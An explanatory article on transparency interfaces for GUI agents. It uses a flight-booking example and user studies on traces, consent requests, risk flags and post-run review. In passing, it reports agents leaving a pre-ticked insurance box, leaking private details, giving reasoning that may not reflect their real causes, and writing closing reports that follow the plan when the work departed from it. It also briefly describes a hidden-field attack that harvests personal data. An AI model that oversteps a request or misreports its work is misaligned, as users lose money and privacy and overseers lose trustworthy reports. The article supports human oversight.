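# How much an AI agent should show its users: information depth, consent dialogues, risk indicators and logs

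## What agent transparency interfaces show, and why showing more can help less

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by reading the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling much as a person would. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a large language model chooses each action based on screenshots or the code behind the page. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer GUI agents that work inside a web browser.

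Because an AI agent acts in the user's place, the user relies on the transparency interface to learn what happened. This interface is everything the product shows about what the agent is doing, has done or wants to do. Its information depth is the amount of detail it gives about the agent's operations, which can range from a one-line result to every action and screenshot. More detail gives users more to judge by, but it also takes time to read, may go unread, and can leave people feeling that they have checked something when they haven't.

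### One booking, five things to show

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct return flight from Manchester to Lisbon, out on Friday and back on Monday, with hand luggage only. The agent needs about 60 steps. It opens a comparison site, closes a cookie banner, enters the dates, follows a link to the airline, picks two flights, types in the passenger's name and passport number, and pays. At step 41, it reaches a page where the airline has already ticked a box for £24 of travel insurance. The agent leaves the box ticked and clicks "Continue", which raises the total from £187 to £211. This is a small case of overreach, an action that goes beyond the user's task.

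A live view would show the user the browser window itself, with a second or two at step 41 to spot the tick. A trace is a record of plans, actions, reasons and screenshots that the user can read during or after the run. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes both for Google's browser. The agent details each step in a side panel as it works in a tab, and the user can pause it or take over at any time. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, let people switch between an activity view with the model's reasoning and actions and a simplified picture of the desktop, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT.

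An in-context consent dialogue is a request for permission shown just before the agent takes a particular action or uses particular data. For the flight, it would appear just before the payment. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* distinguishes permission to visit a website from approval of consequential actions on it, so a user who has already allowed the airline's site should still be asked before the agent pays. Anthropic lets users of its Chrome extension choose how often the agent asks, from before every action to never. A risk indicator is a label, colour, icon or score that shows how dangerous or sensitive an action is, such as an amber "spends money" tag beside the payment step.

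The log is the stored record of the run, whether or not the user ever sees it. People easily confuse it with the trace, which Chrome calls a "work log", but the two can differ a good deal. ChatGPT agent's users could read its actions on screen, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the compliance logs for business customers contained the conversations and not the individual actions. OpenAI keeps no separate complete record of what Codex, its coding agent, does through the Codex Chrome extension. It stores only what entered the agent's working context, such as page text, screenshots and tool calls.

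### Steering, consenting and reconstructing

The right amount of detail depends on what the reader will use it for. Someone steering the agent needs to see its progress and direction at a glance, early enough to redirect it. The dates, the airline and the running price would be enough. Someone deciding whether to consent needs a few exact facts about one action: the amount, the recipient, what the payment is for, and whether the airline will refund it. Step 41 is relevant to that decision, but most of the other steps before the payment are not.

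If the user disputes the £24 charge three weeks later and wants to reconstruct what happened, the complete record is useful, with times and screenshots, because nobody could have known in advance which step would matter. Its length does less harm here because the reader has a question and can search for the answer.

People who build agents tend to think that users want less detail than developers do. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants prototyped agents. As developers, they wanted a fuller picture of how the agent would approach a task, but they supposed that end users might prefer less, perhaps only the names of actions and no plans. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports a similar difference, based on interviews with early builders of systems in which several language-model agents divide up the work. Developers want detailed internal visibility,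 while users need the complexity simplified, but not oversimplified. One interviewee described the users' demand as "prove it!", which is a demand for assurance and not necessarily for more detail. These are builders' views of what users want, and the information users want may not be what helps them catch a mistake.

### How more detail can lower the catch rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong or unwanted actions that users detect or block. For a user to catch the insurance, the interface has to show it, and the user has to notice it, understand that the tick means £24 extra, and do something about it. The trade-off is therefore a product:

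chance of catching an error = P(shown) × P(noticed if shown) × P(understood if noticed) × P(acted on if understood)

This chain comes from research on warnings. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* follows a security message from delivery, where the user must notice it and attend to it for long enough, through comprehension to application. She offered the stages as a checklist for working out why a safeguard that relies on people failed, and cautioned that people may skip or repeat some of them. All the numbers below are invented. Giving each stage a probability makes the chain look more precise than it is, but it shows how the chances of success at each stage combine.

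| Design | Shown | Noticed | Understood | Acted on | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Full trace | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Layered view, doubtful points flagged | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

People read the short summary, but it omits half of all errors. The full trace includes every error, but someone skimming its 60 entries notices only one in five, and even a user who stops at an entry like "click Continue" learns little from it about insurance. As a result, users catch less than half as many errors with the full trace as with the summary. The layered view gives a brief overview, flags the steps that look doubtful, and keeps the rest a click away. It misses some errors that the trace contains, but users still catch more errors with it than with either alternative.

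With these numbers, the full trace would match the summary if readers noticed about 53% of the errors in it instead of 20%. A patient auditor might manage that, and so might anyone reading a four-step trace. The layered view would do worse than the plain summary if it surfaced fewer than two in three errors, so its value depends on how well the product picks out doubtful steps. The model illustrates how more detail can lower the catch rate but doesn't prove that it always does. It also leaves out reading time, false alarms from flags, and the difference in severity between a stray £24 and a leaked passport number.

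Evidence that the second factor can fall this way comes from studies of decision aids, not agents. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's internal weights. A few apartments were odd, for instance one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced them far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected those prices less than people who couldn't. The odd room counts were on everyone's screen, so P(shown) was the same for both groups, but people who saw the weights seem to have been less likely to notice them.

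The third experiment found no such harm. Its participants had written down their own price estimates before they saw the model, which may have made them look at each apartment carefully. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights again did worse than those who didn't, and with it the gap essentially disappeared. That is encouraging for the layered view, but the experimenters knew which apartments were unusual and flagged exactly those, whereas an agent has to guess which of its 60 steps to flag.

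Detail can also help when it is structured. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20 users caught more errors with a graph of the agent's finished workflow than without it. By contrast, earlier work they review found that raw execution logs were too verbose even for developers to diagnose faults with.

### Four terms for what goes wrong, and one remedy

Comprehension is a user's ability to say correctly what the agent did or will do and what follows from it. A user can watch all 60 steps and feel thoroughly informed, but still be unable to say what the £211 paid for.

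Overreliance means accepting an agent's output or request when it is wrong. The clearest evidence here comes from *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024). In the study, 300 people in the United States each did a writing task, such as answering an email, and then saw an AI agent's version. The researchers had chosen six scenarios in which the agent's text revealed something sensitive, such as a therapy patient's progress or confidential news from work. Even so, 48% of participants preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Participants later rated how harmful the disclosures were. By those ratings, harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in their own drafts to 38.4% counting only those who preferred the agent's text, or 55.0% including those who liked both.

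The whole leak was visible on screen in a short text, but many participants judged the reply by its tone or catchy wording instead. The survey did not mention privacy until after they had chosen, so it measured what people notice unprompted. That is probably a good comparison for someone glancing at an agent's work, but not for someone asked directly about a disclosure.

Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that a person sees repeatedly. Cranor warned that frequent interruptions about minor hazards may teach people to ignore similar warnings about serious ones. If the booking agent asked permission at every step, the payment would be around the 58th question. So many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve them with little or no review.

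The usual remedy is progressive disclosure, which means showing a short overview first and more detail to those who open it. Springer and Whittaker (2018) arrived at this approach in *Progressive Disclosure* by studying a program that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. In their first study, 100 people used two versions. One had a single gauge for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word by the mood the program assigned to it. People expected the word-by-word version to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggest that the colouring distracted them and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about how the program worked.

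Springer and Whittaker concluded that users may benefit at first from simplified feedback that hides potential errors while they build a working picture of the system. That is reasonable for a mood gauge, but someone supervising an agent with a credit card is there to find the errors. An agent's interface can still start with an overview and leave detail to later layers, as long as the overview puts the doubtful steps at the top.

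### Chen and colleagues on evaluating GUI agents

Most testing of GUI agents measures whether they finish tasks and how quickly. Chen, Guo and colleagues argued in the April 2025 position paper *Toward a Human-Centered Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy LLM-Powered GUI Agents* that evaluators should also test privacy and security with people involved. They reasoned that a person who asks a chatbot for travel advice can leave out sensitive details, but an agent that books the flight needs the person's real name, card and account. The agent also submits these details without the pauses in which a person filling in a form might reconsider.

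They list five challenges for the humans who do the evaluating:

1. The systems are complex and much of the data moves out of sight, so evaluators need more knowledge and a better mental picture of the agent.
2. Ordinary users do more and more of the overseeing, without the training that professional evaluators get.
3. People trust AI too much and think too little about privacy.
4. Agents produce text and a stream of visual actions together, which makes it tiring to follow many steps.
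5. If evaluators take users' actual behaviour as the standard, they may end up endorsing privacy violations.

The first challenge limits how much any trace can help. Chen and colleagues cite an attack by Liao and colleagues that planted an invisible field in a real web page. The agent read the page's code and typed personal information into the field. A user watching the page would not have seen the field, even with a screenshot of every step, so P(shown) for that error is close to zero and the 1.0 in the table above is too high. The second and third challenges affect users' understanding and willingness to object, and the fourth affects whether they notice errors.

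The fifth challenge is deciding what counts as an error. An evaluator who assumes that users want every action they approve would score the insurance as a success if the user clicked "Pay". Chen and colleagues report that recent studies suggest a better standard is informed preferences, meaning what people choose once they understand the consequences. But these are hard to elicit, and acting on one user's preferences can still expose someone else's secrets. Chen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to go beyond general privacy norms and individual preferences and assess how the agent's actions affect the privacy of everyone involved.

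One proposed remedy is in-context consent. Before a privacy-sensitive step, such as sending an email or making a transaction, the agent should show the user a structured consent request with an explanation that draws on the site's privacy policy. Users should also be able to adjust the settings to trade convenience against protection.

The paper argues from earlier studies and tests no interface, so it doesn't estimate how many bad actions such requests would stop. Its one demonstration, in which Anthropic's agent gave a fake driver's licence number to a phishing site built by the authors, is about the agent's judgement, not the user's. Much of the case for the third challenge rests on the email study by Zhang and colleagues, whose three authors also co-wrote the position paper. A consent request also gives the user one more thing to notice and understand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge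 that explanations reduce overreliance only if people stop to think about them, and can otherwise make the AI look more rational than it is. In the booking example, a well-timed request to pay £211 is still inadequate if it doesn't list the insurance.

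## Choosing what to show while the agent works

By the time the booking agent asks for £211, it has made most of the choices behind that total. A user who follows the run can correct the agent along the way and may notice that the price has changed. While the agent works, the product can show the agent's plan, a line of narration for each step, the live screen, the model's reasoning, a short progress summary, or a combination of these.

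*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* lists 21 things a designer has to consider. The researchers drafted the list after trying out eleven GUI agents or watching demonstrations of them, then discussed the draft with eight designers, engineers and researchers. Six of the considerations concern what users see of the agent's activity, namely its reasoning, its plan, its next step, its status (such as running or waiting for an answer), how it describes each action, and where it is acting and whether the history stays available. The list doesn't rank the options, and the study didn't measure how well people understood any of them.

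### Five displays and what they cost

A plan takes the least attention, because the user reads it once, before the agent starts. For the flight it might have five lines: compare fares, pick the cheapest direct return, enter the passenger's details, decline extras, pay. The user can catch a misunderstanding, such as the wrong airport, before the agent books anything. But a plan can't cover what the agent didn't foresee. If it includes "decline extras" and the agent then leaves the insurance ticked, the plan has made things worse by giving the user a reason to believe that no extras were bought. A product that shows a plan therefore also has to show when the agent departs from it.

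Step narration names each action as the agent takes it. The user learns what has happened and in what order, but may have to read up to 60 lines in a few minutes. The wording matters a lot, because almost anyone who read "Accepted £24 travel insurance" would be alerted to a purchase that "Clicked Continue" would hide. The agent usually writes its own narration, so if it overlooked the ticked box, the narration won't mention it.

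The live screen doesn't depend on the agent's description, so the user can see the box even if the agent missed it. It requires the most continuous attention of the five, and it is useless to anyone who has stepped away. People seem to want it, though. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people gave instructions to an "agent" that was really a researcher in another room moving the mouse. The participants booked holiday rentals or shopped online, and the researcher made some deliberate mistakes. Participants said that the agent's actions should always be visible on screen, and one said this gave "a perception that human still have control".

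That remark shows that the person felt in control, but not that they would catch a mistake. All 20 participants also worked for one large technology company and had some earlier exposure to GUI agents, so they may have been more patient about watching a cursor than most customers would be.

Reasoning text is the model's written account of why it is taking a step. It could explain what the other displays don't, such as why the agent chose the 19:40 flight over the 17:15. But it takes the longest to read, can scroll past too quickly, and may not give the real reason.

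Users can take in a progress summary at a glance, such as "On the airline's site, two flights selected, £187 so far." It helps them see whether the agent is on course, but they can't use it to check anything it leaves out. A running total would help them notice the insurance, but only if they remembered the earlier figure. Showing the change as well, as in "£211, up £24", means they don't have to remember it.

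How much people want to hear from an agent while it works depends on what they asked it to do. Cheng and colleagues found that participants with a specific goal expected little interaction and were happy for the agent to report back at the end. Those who were exploring, such as by planning a trip to an unfamiliar country, wanted suggestions and a say in each decision. One participant didn't mind the agent guessing when the possible outcomes were similar, but did mind when it chose between two quite different products. People can also want detail without wanting interruptions. A participant who imagined automating an exact, repeated sequence wanted the agent to be "very prescriptive and verbose about what it's doing", but to leave them alone until it finished.

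### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

The most direct evidence on live viewing comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Dark patterns are interface designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as the airline's ticked insurance box. The researchers built 16 mock websites in the style of well-known shopping, social media and video sites, each with one manipulative design.

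Twenty-two adults did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a GUI agent from early 2025, on the other eight. The supervised runs were recordings that showed the agent's plan as text in one panel and the browser in the other. Participants could pause a recording. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection. Nobody told them beforehand that the study was about manipulation.

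The results are avoidance rates, meaning the share of people who ended a task without falling for the manipulation, whether or not they noticed it. Supervisors did better than people working alone on ten of the 16 tasks and worse on two. On the other four, everybody avoided the manipulation in both conditions. The paper's text counts 14 improved tasks, which seems to include those four. The largest gain was on preselected options, where avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. About eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by roughly nine points.

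How much of the improvement came from the people is hard to say. In an earlier phase of the same work, Operator ran the 16 tasks without a supervisor. It avoided the manipulation on 11 of them and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Splitting the human results the same way gives these simple averages:

| Tasks, by what Operator did unsupervised | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
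|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks where it avoided the manipulation | 90% | 98% |
| 5 tasks where it stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings matched those earlier runs, a supervisor could score well on the 11 tasks in the first row by letting the video play. The five tasks in the second row better test what a person adds. Supervision helped on those, but people still fell for the manipulation nearly half the time, even with an agent inclined to ask.

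The way participants supervised also makes the result look better than it is. They often stopped a run because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and this avoided the manipulation whether or not they had seen it. Stopping so readily would be a problem at home, where a stopped run means no flight, but the avoidance rate doesn't count needless stops.

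Awareness, however, was lower when participants supervised the agent. Asked after each task whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they said no in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of unsupervised ones. A seven-point gap among 22 people is weak evidence by itself, but the interviews support it. Tang and colleagues call the effect attentional tunnelling, meaning that people focused on the path the agent had chosen and lost sight of the rest of the page. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but later went back to the website and decided they were probably too small.

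The display made this harder. Eight people said they switched back and forth between the text panel and the browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had chosen something, and this effort left less attention for judging the page. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, putting short notes and highlights on the live page, with a compact timeline and easy ways to pause or undo.

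In the flight example, a user whose attention has tunnelled on the cursor as it moves to "Continue" could easily miss a tick box a few centimetres away. That user also needs to see other fares beside the chosen one to compare them, and listing the next two cheapest direct flights would take two lines. This evidence is limited because the participants watched a recording with invented personal details, had no money at risk and couldn't take over the mouse. Newer agents may also fail on different things.

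### Leaks in plain view

Seeing a manipulative page may not make people warier of delegating to an agent. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 39 people six online tasks each, on copies of real websites altered to compromise users' privacy or security. Before and after each task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to hand such a task to a GUI agent. Their willingness didn't change significantly for any of the six kinds of alteration.

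This result suggests that people learn little from exposure to a hazard when nobody points it out. Chen and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have realised anything was wrong. In one condition, 38 of the 39 accepted a privacy policy they should have refused. The participants did the tasks themselves rather than watching an agent, so the result doesn't show that people keep trusting agents after watching them fail. The paper is less reliable on how often people fell for the alterations, since for one kind its table gives 76.9% and its text 35.9%.

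The email study by Zhang and colleagues gives a clearer picture of how many people notice a problem unprompted. Participants compared their own message with an agent's draft that leaked private information. Only 85 of the 300 (28.3%) rejected the draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 60 rejected it mainly because they preferred their own voice. They avoided the leak by luck, and would probably have accepted a draft that matched their tone better.

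When writing their own messages, one group of 64 people revealed only 9.6% of what they later rated as harmful. The messages they favoured revealed between 70.6% and 100% of it, depending on how people who liked both drafts are counted. More than half of this group praised the agent's draft for its extra detail, which they took as a sign that it was useful or accurate, even though some of that detail was the leaked information.

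After participants had chosen, the researchers explained the contextual privacy norms involved by stating what kind of information the message disclosed, who would receive it, and whose privacy it affected. The share of participants who raised a privacy concern about such agents rose from 15.3% before the task to 36.7% after it. Median trust in the agent, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5 to 2 among the 85 who had spotted the leak, but stayed at 6 among 58 people who favoured the agent's draft and rated none of its disclosures harmful.

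These norms changed what participants said and some groups' trust. The study doesn't show whether the norms would have changed anyone's choice, because participants didn't choose again. Participants also saw the agent's draft a second time with the sensitive passages highlighted, so the study can't separate the effect of the norms from that of the highlighting. Even with both, nearly two-thirds mentioned no privacy concern.

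Still, the three facts are short enough to show during a run. Before the booking agent submits the passport number, the display could show "Passport number, to the airline, to issue your ticket." If the recipient is wrong, the user can see that and object, which a step description such as "Filled in form" wouldn't allow.

### What operators gain from seeing more

People have supervised automated machinery for much longer than they have supervised GUI agents, and researchers in that field have a model of what to show. The situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, takes its name from situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. It has three levels, here with the flight as an example:

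- **Level 1, what the agent is doing.** Its current state, goal and plan: on the extras page, total £211.
- **Level 2, why.** Its reasoning and priorities: insurance left on because the airline had already selected it.
- **Level 3, what it expects to happen.** Its projections and how uncertain they are: continuing will buy £24 of cover, and a refund after payment is doubtful.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent automation, eight of them based on SAT. Just over half had military settings, such as directing drones. Others involved self-driving cars, air traffic control or a nuclear control room.

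The benefits of transparency depended on what people had to do with the information. In six experiments, participants responded to proposals, for instance by choosing between two plans for a drone search. More transparency made them more accurate in several of these experiments, though it made them faster in some and slower in others. In five more, participants supervised the automation and could step in, and more transparency often helped them react faster or catch more problems. In the other six, participants only monitored the automation, which is the closest of the three tasks to watching an agent's live screen. Those results were mixed, with little sign of better performance.

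Workload rose with transparency in two experiments, and fell or didn't change in the others that reported it. Two earlier and smaller reviews, which van de Merwe and colleagues summarise, reached more cautious conclusions. Each covered five experiments. One concluded that adding transparency didn't consistently improve performance, and the other found the evidence for the models incomplete or inconclusive.

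Where information appears may matter as much as how much is shown. Skraaning and Jamieson, whose work the review includes, ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. When information about automatic activity appeared largely beside the relevant component on their displays, the operators responded faster and found the task less complex. In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. The operators detected fewer deviations and checked less of the system's information than they did without those displays. The automation differed as well as the layout, so the difference in results can't be attributed to layout alone, but the third result resembles the trouble that Tang and colleagues' participants had with two panels.

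Trained operators probably benefit more from information depth than consumers do. A control-room operator knows the plant, sees the same displays every shift, knows which deviations matter, and is there to watch. Someone booking a flight through an agent may do it three times a year, on a website that neither they nor the agent's designer controls, and they delegated the task to avoid having to watch it. In the chain from the previous section, operators are more likely to notice what is shown because watching is their job, and more likely to understand it because they are trained.

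But training can't be the whole explanation, because 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise. These participants did have a bounded task. In one drone experiment, for example, they had to find proposals that broke constraints they had been given. This is encouraging for consumer products, because designers can't train customers but can give them a bounded question. A person can check filled-in answers to "Direct? Hand luggage only? Cheapest?" in seconds, but can't supervise 60 steps that quickly.

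Watching an agent live may also become less useful as agents improve. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which, as automation becomes more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and intervene when needed. A user who has seen an agent make 40 bookings without a mistake has little reason to look closely at the next one.

### Why readable reasoning may be unfaithful

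Thirteen of the 22 participants in Tang and colleagues' study had to guess why the agent made its choices. Showing them the agent's reasoning would tell them why only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the action. Clear and plausible reasoning can still be wrong about what caused the action, because a language model produces its reasoning as text, just as it produces an email, and nothing guarantees that the text mentions the deciding factor.

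Suppose the booking agent picks the flight at the top of the list and writes, "Selected this flight because it is the cheapest." A tester could check this explanation by reordering the list without changing the prices. If the agent again picks whichever flight is at the top and says it chose on price, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible. A user who sees only one run can't detect this, especially when the top flight is the cheapest.

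Tang and colleagues (2025) found that agents' reasoning matches their behaviour less closely than a reader might assume. In the unsupervised phase, they examined the reasoning of six agents across the 16 manipulative websites. No agent explicitly recognised a manipulation on more than six of the sites, although the agents avoided many more manipulations. In one case, GPT-4o resisted an emotional appeal, but the only reason it gave was that it was taking the first reasonably priced item.

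Noticing a risk didn't ensure that agents protected the user from it either. Two agents noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked and left it ticked, one of them because it saw no need to interact with the box. A user skimming that reasoning might well take the mention of the box as evidence of care and move on.

These cases don't establish that the reasoning was unfaithful. GPT-4o may really have taken the first reasonable item, and the agent that left the box alone may have given its true reason. Tang and colleagues didn't run the kind of test described above, so they can't estimate how often the stated reasons are false, but they warn that reasoning written before an action may still be a rationalisation. Operator's explanations were even further removed from its actions, because it didn't show its reasons by default and the researchers asked it to explain each step after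 the task.

They also cite work by Sun and colleagues, in which rewarding models for the quality of each reasoning step improved accuracy and reduced fabrication. They suggest that such training could make reasoning a more trustworthy guide. It might, but a model can learn to write better arguments without those arguments causing what it does.

A product can avoid much of the problem by giving reasons the user can check. A summary such as "£187, direct, leaves Friday 19:40; next cheapest £203" is useful however the model made its choice, provided that the product takes the figures from the page. An account of how the agent weighed convenience against cost helps only if it is true. The product can still offer the full reasoning to users who want it, labelled as the agent's own explanation.

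### Setting the default depth

The following procedure draws on the findings above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It sets what users see without opening anything.

1. **Divide the task where the consequences change.** Sixty steps are too many to consider one by one, but the flight has only five stages that matter: searching, choosing, sending passport details, dealing with extras and paying.
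2. **Estimate the stakes of each stage.** Consider the worst plausible result, including for other people. Zhang and colleagues' participants tended to rate disclosures about others as less harmful than disclosures about themselves, so users' own sense of the stakes is a poor guide here.
3. **Ask whether the user can undo it, and until when.** Unticking the insurance is easy before payment and may be impossible afterwards. Nobody can take back a passport number.
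4. **Work out whether the user is watching.** An open window is weak evidence that anyone is looking at it. If in doubt, assume that they are away.
5. **Match the depth to the answers.** Use a status line where the stakes are low and the user can undo the result. Where a mistake would be serious or permanent, show the exact facts and wait. In between, flag what has changed and carry on.
6. **Flag departures from the request at any depth.** These include a price rise, a change of plan, an option that the website selected, and a choice between several reasonable alternatives.

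Applied to the booking, this gives:

| Stage | What could go wrong | Can the user undo it? | Show if watching | Show if away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for fares | Wasted time | Yes | One status line, with the live screen a click away | Nothing, unless the agent gets stuck |
| Choosing flights | Bad times or a dearer fare | Yes, until payment | The chosen flights and the next two cheapest | The same comparison, held for the payment request |
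| Sending passport details | The number reaches the wrong company | No | Recipient and purpose, before sending | A pause, unless the user has already allowed this |
| Dealing with extras | £24 of unwanted insurance | Yes, until payment | A flag on the page: "£211, up £24 for insurance selected by the airline" | The same flag, held for the payment request |
| Paying | £211 spent on the wrong thing | Depends on the fare | The full breakdown, and a pause | The full breakdown, and a pause |

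A user who watches the whole booking sees one changing status line and four things to read. A user who leaves is interrupted at most twice, and the second interruption still includes the insurance. Without the flag, the extras page would count as minor and reversible and get only a status line, which is how the £24 got through. The flag works only if the product detects the change, so the product should compare the totals on successive pages itself rather than rely on the agent to report the difference.

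What the agent shows by default should depend on the request. "The cheapest direct flight to Lisbon" has one right answer, and the user mainly needs to know whether the agent found it. If the same user asks for "somewhere warm for a long weekend", the most important stage is choosing the destination, and a status line would hide a choice the user wanted to take part in.

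## Helping users check the work afterwards

The user who asked for the Lisbon flight probably did something else while the agent worked through its 60 steps, then came back to a message such as "Done. Return flights to Lisbon, total £211." They can no longer steer the agent, but they have to decide whether the result is right. The interface has to help them do that in less time than it would have taken to book the flight themselves.

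That closing message is weak evidence because the agent writes it itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with logs of their actions, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers. A message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

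Those figures aren't alarming, since a summary is meant to leave things out. The finding about plans is more worrying. Messages didn't generally resemble the agent's plan more than its work, but they increasingly did as the work departed further from the plan. For the flight, an agent that had planned to decline extras could report "no extras added" even if it had added some. The evidence comes only from coding agents, but the problem might also affect GUI agents, since they too write summaries of their own work.

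### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

The obvious alternative is to give the user the whole trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Microsoft Research staff, tested this in the first of its three studies. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a GUI agent whose interface shows the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

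Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once, so that they would divide their attention as they might at work. The tasks were to put a pizza in an online basket, list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and answer a question about the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. The researchers scored what each participant and the agent produced together.

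The pizza order was wrong in one of nine completed attempts and the recipe list in five of ten. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for two side dishes. The log recorded three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

The aquarium question went much worse, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The task was to work out how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save on four visits a year by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

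The participants could have seen the estimate, but nine of the 12 complained that the text, plans or screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Four concentrated on the final result rather than the trace, and four checked further only when something in the result looked unlikely. One participant noticed that the agent had strayed from the official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

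### What a reasonable process leaves out

The arithmetic behind the aquarium question is simple. If A, Y and T are the daily prices for an adult, the five-year-old and the two-year-old, and P is the total price of the passes, then:

saving = 4 × (2A + Y + T) − P

A $1 error in the youth price therefore changes the answer by $4, and a $1 error in the adult price changes it by $8. An agent can do this arithmetic correctly and still get the answer badly wrong because it chose a wrong price several steps earlier.

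The agent also has to settle things that the question doesn't mention. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed disagreed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Washington residents could also get a different price, but only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. The agent asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

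That assumption seems to have come from the website's layout. The aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and Magentic-UI consistently left it unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum listed all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family *did* live in Washington.

A process summary could describe the aquarium run as "Opened the ticket page, found the prices, found the pass price, calculated the saving." All of that sounds sensible. A list of requirements and assumptions would bring out what it glosses over. Requirements are conditions that the answer has to meet, which a product can largely work out before the run. Assumptions are choices the agent made along the way that affect the answer. An illustrative list for the aquarium might look like this:

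| Item | Status | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: find the adult price | Found | $8 in the answer for each $1 |
| Requirement: find the youth price | Not found, so the agent estimated it | $4 in the answer for each $1 |
| Requirement: count four visits | Met | Multiplies every ticket price |
| Assumption: not a Washington resident | Chosen by the agent | May change the ticket prices |
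| Assumption: one day's price applies to all visits | Chosen by the agent | Prices vary by day |

The user can see that the second line is a problem without having followed the run. They can also immediately answer the residency question, which the agent could not answer through any amount of checking.

Unstated conditions are especially dangerous because the run still looks finished. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared how agents performed with full instructions and with versions whose constraints were missing or ambiguous. With the incomplete versions, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73 points.

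### Flowchart, citations or specification

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. The flowchart showed the main actions as linked boxes. The citation view gave a short written answer and a justification, with clickable underlined phrases. The specification view listed requirements, with ticks beside the completed ones, and then assumptions. Clicking an item in any view opened screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace remained available at the side.

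Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, each judged nine finished runs. Every view came with two incorrect outputs and one correct one. Participants could call an output correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell.

| View | Accuracy on wrong outputs | Average time on wrong outputs | Accuracy on right outputs | Average time on right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
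| Flowchart | 39% | 427 s | 92% | 320 s |
| Citation | 52% | 294 s | 83% | 574 s |
| Specification | 65% | 542 s | 100% | 492 s |

The flowchart did worst on the wrong outputs, and participants' explanations suggest why. Across the three views, six people defended a wrong answer by saying that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible order of steps shows that the agent's approach was good, but the errors were in how it carried out individual steps.

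Visible evidence could mislead people in the same way. Four participants accepted wrong answers partly because they could see supporting material. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites similar research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Participants still wanted to see the agent's process. They turned to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One complained that the specification left the context "very torn apart". They used the sequence of steps to compare the agent's route with the one they would have taken, and to find where it first went wrong. Eight participants also ranked the displays by how well they expected each to support checking. The full trace came first, although it came last when all 12 ranked the displays by preference.

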